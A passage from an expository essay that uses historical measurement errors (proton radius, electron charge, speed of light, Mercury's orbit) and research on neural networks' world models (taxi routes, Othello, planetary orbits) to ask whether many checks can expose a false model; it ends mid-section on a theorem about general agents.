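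CODATA's 2022 adjustment, made without these last results, called the puzzle "not yet solved". Without the muonic data it gave 0.8529 ± 0.0043, still 2.8 standard deviations too high. Miller considers the matter settled in favour of the small radius. That seems right for spectroscopy, but the scattering results are less consistent. In 2019 the PRad experiment at Jefferson Lab in Virginia found about 0.831, 5.8 per cent below the most precise earlier scattering result, from Mainz in 2010. Some reanalyses of the Mainz data also give the small radius, and CODATA left scattering out of its 2022 adjustment because analysts could not agree on how to treat the data. An improved version of PRad began taking data in March 2026.

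Miller thinks the uncertainty on the old hydrogen average was too small, though he doesn't trace the average to a single mistake. It was calculated as if its fifteen results were independent, but most used the same 1S–2S frequency. The three that did not need that frequency gave 0.868 ± 0.022, little more than one standard deviation from the muonic value. Sharing the frequency may explain little of the understated uncertainty, though. Maisenbacher and colleagues, who also rely on it, put the correlation between the recent hydrogen radii below 0.05, because the frequency is known so precisely that it adds almost no error.

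The older measurements were also individually imprecise. If all fifteen had been equally precise, an uncertainty of 0.0077 on their average would imply about 0.03 on each, nearly as large as the gap between the two radii. The case for 0.88 therefore depended on errors averaging out across the fifteen, and on a scattering method whose result varied with the choice of curve. Although the two methods agreed, neither was very good at detecting an error of 4 per cent.

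### The charge of the electron

Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge had a more definite fault. He sprayed tiny drops of oil between two metal plates and timed each one as it fell under gravity and then rose in an electric field. Air resists a small sphere in proportion to its radius, its speed and the viscosity of the air, so the falling speed gives the size of the drop and therefore its weight. Comparing the two speeds then gives the electric force. The charge on the drop is

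$$e_n = \frac{4\pi}{3}\left(\frac{9\eta}{2}\right)^{3/2}\frac{(v_1+v_2)\,\sqrt{v_1}}{F\,\sqrt{g(\sigma-\rho)}}$$

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the falling and rising speeds, *F* is the strength of the field, *σ* and *ρ* are the densities of oil and air, *g* is the strength of gravity and *η* is the viscosity of air. The charges on different drops came out as whole multiples of one smallest charge, which is the electron's.

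Millikan (1910) wrote that the method was limited only by how accurately the viscosity of air could be measured. In *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant* (1913), he reported that the drops agreed so well that any appreciable error must lie in the constants of the formula, which he had spent about three years remeasuring. His final figure for the electron's charge was 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. (The charges below leave out the factor of 10⁻¹⁹.) APS Physics, a magazine of the American Physical Society, gives his error bar as 0.2 per cent.

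The modern value of the electron's charge is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so Millikan's was about 0.6 per cent too low. Most of the error came from his figure for the viscosity of air, according to the American Institute of Physics's history pages. Because the formula raises viscosity to the power of three halves, a figure 0.4 per cent too low would have been enough to cause the whole error. Millikan used the same figure for every drop, so measuring more drops would not have reduced the error it caused.

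X-rays provided a route that does not involve air. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly at angles that depend on their wavelength and on the spacing of its atoms, so a known wavelength gives the spacing. In rock salt, where the atoms sit at the corners of cubes of side *d*, the number of molecules in the standard amount is

$$N = \frac{M}{2\rho d^3}$$

where *M* is the mass of that amount, *ρ* is now the density of the salt, and the 2 appears because each unit of salt contains two atoms. Chemists knew from electrolysis that *N* electrons carry about 96,500 coulombs, and dividing by *N* gives the charge of one.

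The X-ray wavelength has to be measured without relying on Millikan's charge. If a physicist used Millikan's charge to calculate the spacing of a crystal, then used that spacing to find the wavelength, the method would give Millikan's charge back. Experimenters avoided this circularity by measuring the wavelength with ruled gratings, which are plates with fine grooves a known distance apart. The measurement also has to be precise, because an error of 0.1 per cent in the wavelength becomes an error of 0.3 per cent in the charge.

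SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* lists the results. Raymond Birge's 1929 survey of the physical constants gave 1.5911 ± 0.0016. Erik Bäcklin's X-ray value that year was higher, at 1.5988 ± 0.0048, but too imprecise to be decisive. Joyce Bearden reported 1.6031 ± 0.0010 in 1931 and 1.6023 ± 0.00017 in 1935, when Bäcklin and another physicist also got values near 1.603. Bearden's 1935 value was about seven standard deviations above Birge's. In 1936 Gunnar Kellström published a value of 1.6071 ± 0.0037, based on a new figure for the viscosity of air, which was closer to the X-ray values than to Birge's.

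Millikan had identified the weak point in print 25 years earlier and had tried to strengthen it. He lacked a second method of comparable precision that didn't depend on viscosity.

### Newtonian gravity and what the instruments can see

Isaac Newton's law of gravity, published in 1687, passed almost every test for the next two centuries. It accounted for tides, the return of comets and the paths of the planets. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier used the law to work out where an unseen planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune near there in 1846.

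In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury did not fit either. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun moves round slightly faster than the pull of the other planets can explain, by an amount that later measurements put at 43 arcseconds a century, or about an eightieth of a degree. He proposed another unseen planet, and this time astronomers looked for it and did not find it. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the extra motion per orbit as

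$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1-e^2)}$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the mass of the Sun, *c* is the speed of light, and *a* and *e* are the average radius and the elongation of the orbit. For Mercury this adds up to 43 arcseconds a century. For the Earth, which is further out, it comes to less than 4.

Newton's law of gravity passed thousands of checks, made on different bodies by people with different instruments. These checks were independent in most ordinary senses, but nearly all of them involved weak gravity and speeds far below that of light. Under those conditions, Newton's law and Einstein's theory give almost the same answers, so the checks did not reveal the error in Newton's law.

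This sets a limit on what any collection of channels can establish. Suppose one theory predicts the reading *a*ᵢ on instrument *i*, a rival predicts *b*ᵢ, and the instrument's uncertainty is *σ*ᵢ. The instruments can separate the two theories only if

$$\frac{|a_i-b_i|}{\sigma_i} \gg 1 \quad \text{for at least one } i$$

Checks therefore rule out only theories whose errors are large enough for the instruments to detect, under the conditions people have measured. Perrin's thirteen values, for instance, varied by a quarter of their size, so they could not have exposed an error of 0.6 per cent in the electron's charge. Training on many tasks may likewise leave a learner with a model that, like Newton's law, is false but accurate nearly everywhere people have tried it.

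### Experimenters who stop at the expected answer

When measurements share an input or a theory, a careful reader can look for it in the equations. Measurements can also share an error because the people making them know what answer to expect. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements of the constants, along with the recommended values, and found that physicists had consistently reported uncertainties smaller than their actual errors.

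*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes several measurements of the speed of light that were all too low. Albert Michelson, Francis Pease and Fred Pearson made almost 3,000 observations in California by reflecting light from a rotating mirror. Their value, published in 1935, was 299,774 kilometres a second, to which Birge later attached an uncertainty of 6. Wilmer Anderson and August Hüttel then used a different technique, which splits modulated light between two paths of different length and compares the signals electrically. They got 299,771 ± 15 and 299,771 ± 10. After reviewing the evidence in 1942, Birge recommended 299,776 ± 4. The true value is about 299,792, four of his standard deviations higher.

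In 1957 Birge reviewed eight results from that period, which six investigators had obtained by four different methods. The results agreed with one another about twice as well as expected from their stated uncertainties. Each method had its own sources of error, so it was very odd that they all erred in the same direction by about the same amount. Birge thought the explanation lay in how experimenters work. A new precision experiment has many faults at first and gives results far from the accepted value. The experimenter looks for faults and removes them until the result is close to that value, and then stops.

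This can happen without anyone cheating. Each correction may be justified, but experimenters search thoroughly for faults that move the result away from the expected figure and not at all for faults that move it closer. Birge played some part in this himself. He had suggested 299,776 as early as 1934, and he got the uncertainty of 6 for the California result by excluding a broad spread of observations he judged bad. With all the observations included, the standard deviation is 13.3, which puts the modern value only about 1.3 standard deviations away, an unremarkable difference.

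Part of the correction came from people using radar to measure distances. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals between aircraft and ground stations, and converting a time into a distance requires the speed of light. The official figure gave systematically wrong distances, and 299,787.6 worked better. Carl Aslakson found a similar mismatch between American radar distances and ground surveys. After checking his equipment and calculations, he tried adjusting the speed of light and got 299,792.4. Mary Jane Camplair at the Army Map Service, working separately on the same mismatch, found a correction that implied 299,792.3. This is close to the process that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Laboratories using different methods had settled on a false value, and the error showed up when people used that value to locate aircraft.

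Large errors of this kind also occur outside a few famous constants. If errors followed the usual bell curve, two measurements of the same thing would differ by five or more standard deviations in fewer than one in a million comparisons. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) studied 41,000 measurements from several sciences and found that such disagreements are far more common than that.

Some physicists now hide the answer from themselves until they have finished making corrections. When the Fermilab laboratory near Chicago measured the magnetism of the muon, an outsider shifted the rate of the experiment's clock by a secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data, each adding another hidden shift. They compared results only when every group had finished, and removed the clock's shift only after they had decided to publish. The groups could not stop making corrections when they reached the expected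 answer, because they could not tell how far they were from it. This procedure removes one common cause of error, but it would not have helped Millikan, whose value for the viscosity of air was wrong regardless of what he expected to find.

### When varied evidence adds nothing

The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy is that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) tested it with a probability model in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* and found exceptions. In their model, an instrument is either reliable or gives random results. Two positive results from one instrument are some evidence that its results aren't random, and in some cases this supports the hypothesis more than a positive result from a second instrument that might also be random.

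Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that a bad instrument is usually biased in one direction, as Millikan's oil-drop measurements were. If bad instruments are modeled that way, two fully independent instruments always do better than one. But Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that testing different consequences of the same hypothesis, which is another kind of variety, can still backfire.

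Their figures are easier to follow in a medical example. Half of a clinic's patients have an infection. Each of two markers appears in the blood of 33 per cent of infected patients and 1 per cent of the others, and within each group the markers occur independently. The laboratory has a 75 per cent chance of being sound, in which case it always reports correctly. If it is faulty, there is a 33 per cent chance that it calls every sample positive, and otherwise it calls every sample negative.

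If 10,000 infected and 10,000 uninfected patients each have a separate laboratory, 3,300 of the infected patients test positive on the first marker, 2,475 at sound laboratories and 825 at laboratories that call everything positive. Of the uninfected patients, 900 test positive, 75 at sound laboratories and 825 at laboratories that call everything positive. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 3,300 in 4,200, or 0.79, chance of being infected.

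Suppose the same laboratory then reports that the second marker is positive too. Only about 11 per cent of infected patients have both, so sound laboratories account for 817 infected patients and one uninfected patient, while faulty ones still account for 825 of each. The chance of infection falls to 1,642 in 2,468, or 0.67. A second piece of favourable evidence, on a different marker, has made the infection less likely, because a faulty laboratory has become the better explanation. The same formulas also cover a second laboratory unrelated to the first:

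| Chance of infection after two positive reports | Same marker twice | Two different markers |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Two unrelated laboratories | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Changing the laboratory matters much more here than changing the marker. If a group of raters shares a bias, having them score a chatbot on many qualities is like testing many markers in one laboratory.

Claveau and Grenier show that testing a different consequence of a hypothesis can provide weaker support than repeating the same test, but only when each consequence is more likely to be absent if the hypothesis is false than to be present if it is true. Many good medical tests meet this condition. Repeating the same test does better in 28 per cent of the possible combinations of settings with one laboratory, and in 18 per cent with two. Those are shares of a mathematical space, so they don't measure how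 often this happens with real evidence. When independence is a matter of degree, making the sources somewhat more independent can also weaken the evidence in some of their numerical results. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* uses a model in which reliable instruments make random errors and biased ones are not perfectly consistent, and the exceptions take up considerably less of the space. The thesis that varied evidence is stronger seems safe as a rule of thumb, and the exceptions are most useful as a reminder to ask whether one bad source could have produced all the results.

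Scientists usually call two methods independent when they use different materials, instruments or theories. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, question this usage. A different condition, the one Salmon applied to the diners, guarantees that two favourable results support a hypothesis more than one does. Under this condition, neither result changes the chance of the other, given the truth or falsity of the hypothesis.

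Methods can satisfy the first description and fail the second. In one of Stegenga and Menon's examples, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, California. The killer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Each trait occurs in 60 per cent of the La Jolla suspects and 40 per cent of the rest, so each clue alone makes it more likely that the killer came from La Jolla. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 per cent of the rest, so together the clues reduce that chance from a half to a third. The tests for hair and blood have nothing in common. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't claim that such cases are common.

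Measurements can also share an error for a more ordinary reason, which is that their methods share a step. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James described a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, which he had seen with both light and electron microscopes after preserving the cells in several ways. Biochemists spent years trying to discover its function. Most biologists later concluded that preparing the samples had created the mesosome, and Stegenga and Menon attribute the false agreement to a technique that his methods shared.

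All real methods share some background theory, which does little harm if the theory is almost certainly true. The risk of a shared error grows with the doubt about what the methods have in common. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty used six kinds of test to argue that the substance carrying hereditary traits between bacteria was DNA. Critics replied that all six relied on the same purified extract, which might have contained up to 5 per cent protein without the chemical tests detecting it. That was a reasonable objection to counting the tests as six separate pieces of evidence, although the substance turned out to be DNA.

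## Trained models that pass one test and fail another: taxi routes and planetary orbits

Avery's critics complained that his six tests all used the same extract, and a similar complaint applies to how neural networks train. A network may make billions of predictions during training, but if they are all of one kind, such as the next turn on a taxi route, they amount to repeated readings from one channel. Keyon Vafa of Harvard University and his colleagues have run two experiments on what networks learn from such training. They chose worlds whose rules they knew completely, so they could compare each network's world model with the truth. Both times the networks excelled at the task they had trained on but mostly did poorly at closely related tasks.

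### Learning Manhattan from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots, on routes through Manhattan. They never gave the networks a map. Each training example was an origin, a destination and the directions between them, such as north, north, east. The network learned to predict each direction from what came before it. The researchers' encoding of the real street plan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

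The researchers made three training sets. The first held 2.9 million shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The second held 31 million routes, for which they had lengthened streets at random to imitate traffic. The third held 91 million random walks, which took a random street at every intersection.

The networks then planned trips between pairs of points that had not appeared together in training. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes were possible on the real streets, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Nearly 100 per cent of individual turns were legal. The researchers also used a linear formula called a probe to work out the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity, and the result was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Someone with only these results could reasonably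 have concluded that the networks had learned the map.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues explain what is wrong with the turn-by-turn check using a version of the game Connect-4. Two players drop disks into a grid with 7 columns and, say, 1,000 rows until it is full, and getting four in a row has no effect. The only illegal move is to drop a disk into a full column. Now take a model that ignores the game entirely and picks a column at random. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of possible boards with no full column is

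$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

Every move is legal on all of those boards, so the model offers a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions even though it has no information about the board.

A longer test exposes it. On an empty board, 1,000 drops into the first column are all legal. If the board starts with a single disk in that column, the last drop is illegal. Every shorter sequence is legal on both boards, so a test of fewer than 1,000 moves can't distinguish a model that can tell these two positions apart from one that can't.

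The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, guarantees that a separating sequence always exists. It applies to any world with a finite number of states, where a state is everything about the present that affects what can legally follow. For a taxi, the state is the current intersection together with the destination, which gives about 21 million combinations. Call two histories *s*₁ and *s*₂ equivalent if every continuation *x* is legal after both or after neither:

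$$s_1 \sim s_2 \iff \text{for every } x:\ (s_1x \text{ is legal} \iff s_2x \text{ is legal})$$

The smallest machine that reproduces the rules has exactly one state for each group of equivalent histories. If two of its states had all the same legal continuations, merging them would give a smaller machine. So for any two different states, at least one sequence is a legal continuation of one but not the other, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that this sequence is short.

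This comes close to the third premise of the argument about channels, that a false world model will fail somewhere. A network that treats two different intersections as the same makes an error that some route would expose, but training can correct the error only if it includes such a route. Vafa and colleagues also prove that a network that makes no errors after any possible history must have recovered the complete rules. None of their networks was quite perfect, and the Connect-4 model shows that a network can be almost perfect while recovering little of the rules.

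### Two stricter tests

The researchers therefore devised two tests to look further ahead. The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. On the real map, the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers drew 30 continuations from the network after the first route, then checked the probability it gave each turn in them after the second. The pair failed if any turn had a probability of 1 per cent or less.

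The distinction test takes two routes that end in different states. Some continuations are legal from the first state but illegal from the second. Recall is the share of these that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Of all the continuations that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second, precision is the share that are in fact legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

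| Training routes | Next turn legal | Position found by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Perfect map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compression test is severe. If 30 continuations contain about 1,000 turns between them, a network that is inconsistent on one turn in 1,400 will fail half of all pairs. The scores also depend on the 1 per cent threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the network trained on random walks did much better, scoring 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97 on the three measures, while the network trained on shortest routes still scored only 0.36, 0.29 and 0.29. The verdict against the shortest-route networks therefore seems secure, but the verdict against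 the random-walk network depends partly on how strict a threshold one chooses.

Testing the networks with detours requires no threshold. The researchers let each network plan a route, but at every step there was a fixed chance that they would replace its turn with a random legal one that kept the destination reachable. The table gives the percentage of routes that stayed on real streets and reached the destination.

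| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A typical route in the first training set has a little under forty turns, so a 1 per cent detour rate should affect about a third of routes. The failure rate rose by about that much, which suggests that a single unexpected turn usually made a trip fail. When the researchers replaced random detours with the legal turn that the network rated least likely, the random-walk network's success at the 75 per cent detour rate fell further, to 51 per cent.

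They also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their algorithm started from the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, adding a false one only when a route made no sense otherwise. Even for the random-walk network, the result contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. In one version the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. These errors can't be explained by a network that had learned the correct map and made occasional random mistakes. When the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled turns at random until the same share of routes was invalid, the map drawn from them was much closer to the real one.

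Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. The traffic set was ten times the size of the shortest-route set, and the network trained on it was about seventeen times larger, yet that network did no better on compression or detours. Random walks take a taxi down streets and into situations that a sensible driver avoids, so training on them checks the network against more of the map.

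Networks trained on the board game Othello show the same contrast. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks, one trained on championship games and one on artificially generated games, which had done about equally well on the older tests. On the compression test, the championship network scored 0.00 and the artificial-games network 0.98. When they replaced a tenth of the moves with other legal ones, the championship network finished only 5 per cent of its games legally, against 97 per cent for the artificial-games network. Ordinary next-move training on the artificial games recovered something very close to the true rules, because those games covered far more of the board positions that a player could reach.

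### Orbits without gravity

The taxi experiment tested networks on the kind of sequence they had trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead studied what a network does when it has to learn something new. Kepler could predict where planets would be from the geometry of their orbits before Newton explained the orbits by a force. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that could predict the planets' positions had also learned the force that explains their orbits.

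They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were very accurate, even for new solar systems. For a single step, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet would stay where it was.

To find out what lay behind this accuracy, they developed a method they call an inductive bias probe. A few examples never settle what the remaining cases should be, so every learner has to extrapolate, and its inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in one way over another. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate according to the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, since under Newton's laws these determine everything that follows. The probe works in four steps:

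1. Invent a small dataset in which each answer depends only on the true state of the world.
2. Train a copy of the network a little further on that dataset, which is called fine-tuning.
3. Record its answers for cases outside the dataset.
4. Repeat with many invented datasets and see which cases tend to get the same answer.

When the world has finitely many states and the answers are yes or no, two numbers summarise the result:

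$$R = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same state}), \qquad D = 1 - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{different states})$$

The researchers rescale both *R* and *D* so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that always answered yes would score perfectly on *R* but fail on *D*.

For the orbits, where states are continuous, they used a version of the test that measures how closely the answers for one case predict the answers for another. After fine-tuning on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, the network often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

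They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which in Newton's law is proportional to the two masses divided by the square of the distance:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

For our own solar system, with 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, the predictions were poor. The researchers also trained the network on force strengths from thousands of other systems and ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits, on its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies:

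| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. As a control, the researchers gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible. But a formula search always returns something, and it can return different formulas for different samples of messy data. The table is therefore good evidence that no simple law fits the network's predictions, but weaker evidence that the network was using five laws. The researchers say only that it behaves as if it were.

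They also ran the probe on smaller worlds. In one, a walker moves along a line of five positions. A transformer that always made legal moves there scored 0.48 on *R* and 0.68 on *D*. A recurrent network, an older design that updates a running summary at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, even though 99.9 per cent of its moves were legal. Part of the reason seems to be that different boards can have the same legal moves, so a network can pass the test used in training without learning the whole board. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to draw the current board, the drawings were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real board.

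A model can score poorly on the probe and still have a good deal of partial knowledge. When the researchers fine-tuned the Othello transformer to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, it was right 96 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for an identical transformer with no Othello training.

### One world model or many separate rules

These results suggest an objection to the argument about channels, which assumes that a learner has a single world model. A learner could instead have a separate rule for each task, and an error in one rule would not spread to the others because nothing connects them. In the earlier example, it might have one table of weights for beams, another of floating depths for hulls and a third of lifting limits for cranes, but no figure for the density of steel. It would pass all three checks and might still fail on a steel anchor.

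*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models in roughly this way, as a "motley mix of mechanisms" in which general principles and shallow shortcuts coexist. It concludes that even broad success cannot show which of the two produced it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that a network can have a partial world model that explains only some of its behaviour. Its example is again Othello, where researchers have found both an internal representation of the board and various brittle rules of thumb in the same network.

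Some evidence points the other way. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on games from more than one set of Othello-like rules and found that they used one shared representation of the board, with a small additional signal for which rules applied, rather than separate models. Networks can evidently develop a shared representation without being required to. But *MetaOthello* also warns that a network's behaviour on positions where the rules agree reveals little about what it will do on the rare positions where they conflict.

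Whether a network learns a map or separate rules probably depends largely on how much capacity the rules require. Memorising the best next turn for every combination of intersection and destination in Manhattan would take about 21 million entries, whereas the map has fewer than 10,000 streets. Even so, the smallest of the taxi transformers has 89 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, so it may have had room for something close to memorisation. A single map would also serve every further task that uses the same streets, such as handling detours or finding the nearest hospital, whereas memorisation would require a new table for each.

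The objection therefore limits the argument without refuting it. Many checks will push a learner towards accuracy on the matters they cover, whether it gets there with one model or with a thousand rules. Whether the accuracy extends to new matters depends on how varied the checks were. (Some theorems do derive an accurate model from success at a wide enough range of goals, but next-turn prediction is a narrow range.)

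### Changing the training

If narrow training is the problem, a different training task might help. In November 2025, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues tried one on the random walks from the taxi study, in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. A transformer can look back at every earlier item in a sequence, so it doesn't have to keep a running summary of the sequence so far. The researchers added a small second network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current internal state and the next item. Training also adjusts the transformer to make this prediction easier.

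They prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the internal state **b** at each step is a *belief state*, meaning that it is as useful for predicting the future as the entire past:

$$P(\text{future}\mid \mathbf{b}_t) = P(\text{future}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

One can start from **b**, predict the next item, use it to predict the next internal state, and continue to the end of the sequence without consulting the past again. A complete copy of the past would also satisfy this definition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a compact summary. In practice, the summary did shrink, with the effective number of dimensions in the internal states falling from 160 to 53.

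| Training method | Compression | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn, one pass through the data (2024 study) | 0.50 | 74% |
| Next turn, six passes | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several turns ahead, six passes | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next turn and next internal state, six passes | 0.71 | 95% |

Training for longer seems to have closed part of the gap, so some of the weakness that Vafa and colleagues found may have come from incomplete training. Predicting several turns ahead did as well on detours as the new method. Maps drawn from the new method's routes had only sparse, mostly local errors, but the model still continued two routes to the same place differently in more than a quarter of cases. The gains were much smaller on ordinary language. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on a set of standard tests rose from 58.8 to 59.2 per cent.

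In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues followed up on the orbit experiment in *From Kepler to Newton*. They traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code, so the network had to learn from training that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and its internal codes represented a circular orbit as four fuzzy clusters. Newton's law depends on distance, and a network that can't place two points accurately is unlikely to compute the distance between them correctly.

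Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added a little random noise to past positions during training so that small errors would not snowball. The predictions improved, but Newton's law did not appear until they made one further change, which was to restrict how much of the past the network could use. In Newtonian mechanics, two recent positions are enough to give the next one, if the time step Δ*t* is short:

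$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the bend due to the Sun's gravity. When the network had only two positions to work with, a linear probe could recover the gravitational force from its internal activity, accounting for 99.9 per cent of the variation, so the network had something like Newton's model. With 100 positions, that figure fell to about 90 per cent, but the probe recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse better than it had with two, so the network now had something like Kepler's model.

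Both models were accurate, and the Keplerian one predicted better because fitting a curve to 100 points averages out the noise. The model that scored better on the usual measure of training success would therefore be less useful outside the task. An ellipse correctly describes one planet going round one sun, but it would be little help with a passing star or a rocket firing its engine. Newton's and Einstein's theories similarly agreed on nearly everything that people had measured, but here training favoured the narrower model.

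The result also falls short of showing that the network recovered the physics. The simulated sun had the same mass in every orbit, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass, one of the things the earlier network got so wrong. The probe shows that the network contains information about the force, but it doesn't show that the network represents or applies a law.

A similar change also helped with *cellular automata*, grids where each cell changes according to the cells around it. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), a small transformer scored 25.8 out of 100 on worlds that were not in its training data. A version with a built-in emphasis on each cell's immediate neighbourhood in the latest frame, and hardly any more parameters, scored 99.9. Adding layers helped less reliably. A four-layer transformer scored 85.6, but an eight-layer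 one scored 52.7.

In the last two cases, researchers who already knew what the right answer looked like built part of it into the network. This is useful engineering, but not an example of the world correcting a false belief. The random walks and synthetic Othello games are better examples, because the improvement there seems to have come from checking the learner on more of its world.

### Much larger systems

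The taxi and orbit networks had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained on a single kind of sequence. Frontier systems, the most capable AI models of their time, are far larger and learn from text, code and images about the same world, so a false belief can lead to errors in many more ways. Results from the small networks therefore cannot show that frontier systems lack coherent world models. But the point from Connect-4 still applies, because a model of any size can get nearly every single step right and still have most of the world wrong.

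Direct tests of large models are few and mostly old. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. It solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about what could still be true. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues showed o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet with ten of its 450 force values filled in, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The models could state Newton's law, but they weren't told that the numbers were forces and apparently didn't connect them to the law. The orbit test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since replaced all four models.

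More recent evidence is mixed. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested frontier reasoning models on hidden layouts that they could infer only from a random walk. Some models had partial success when the layout was a simple line, few could describe a layout perfectly, and extra hints about its shape improved their results. The models first encountered these layouts in a prompt, so the results may be weak evidence of how they represent the world they read about in training.

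*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that use language models to predict the results of their actions, reports that the models identify the next state of a computer screen or program fairly reliably but do much worse on whole procedures. Plans that succeed in a model's predictions usually succeed in reality if the environment is well structured, but less often if it is open-ended. Small errors accumulate over a long plan, so even a good world model should do somewhat worse on long plans. But long plans are also most likely to expose a bad one, because two states that allow the same next step may differ only in what they allow many steps later.

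## What an agent must know to succeed at many goals

A false belief that does no harm in a single step can make a long plan fail, so an agent that carries out many long plans well should have few false beliefs about the things they depend on. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea by proving that any agent that succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate world model, and that an outsider can work out the model from the agent's choices alone. This theorem comes closest to proving what the argument about channels claims about beliefs.

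People usually summarise an older result, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem", as the similar claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, the controller must respond to each state in a fixed way. That response could be the same in every state, so the controller need not model the system in any meaningful sense.

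### Goals, agents and regret

The newer theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states. In each state *s* the agent picks one of at least two actions, and action *a* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability, written *P*ₛₛ′(*a*), or *P* for short. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. In this setting a world model is an estimate of every *P*.

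A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as taking a certain action now, reaching a certain state next, or reaching it eventually. Goals can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. Which alternative is better depends on how likely each is to work, so a robot that does well at many such goals must know something about those probabilities.

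*Regret* is how far an agent's success falls short of the best success possible on the same task. The theorem allows a regret of at most *δ*, as a share of the best possible success, on every goal of up to *n* steps:

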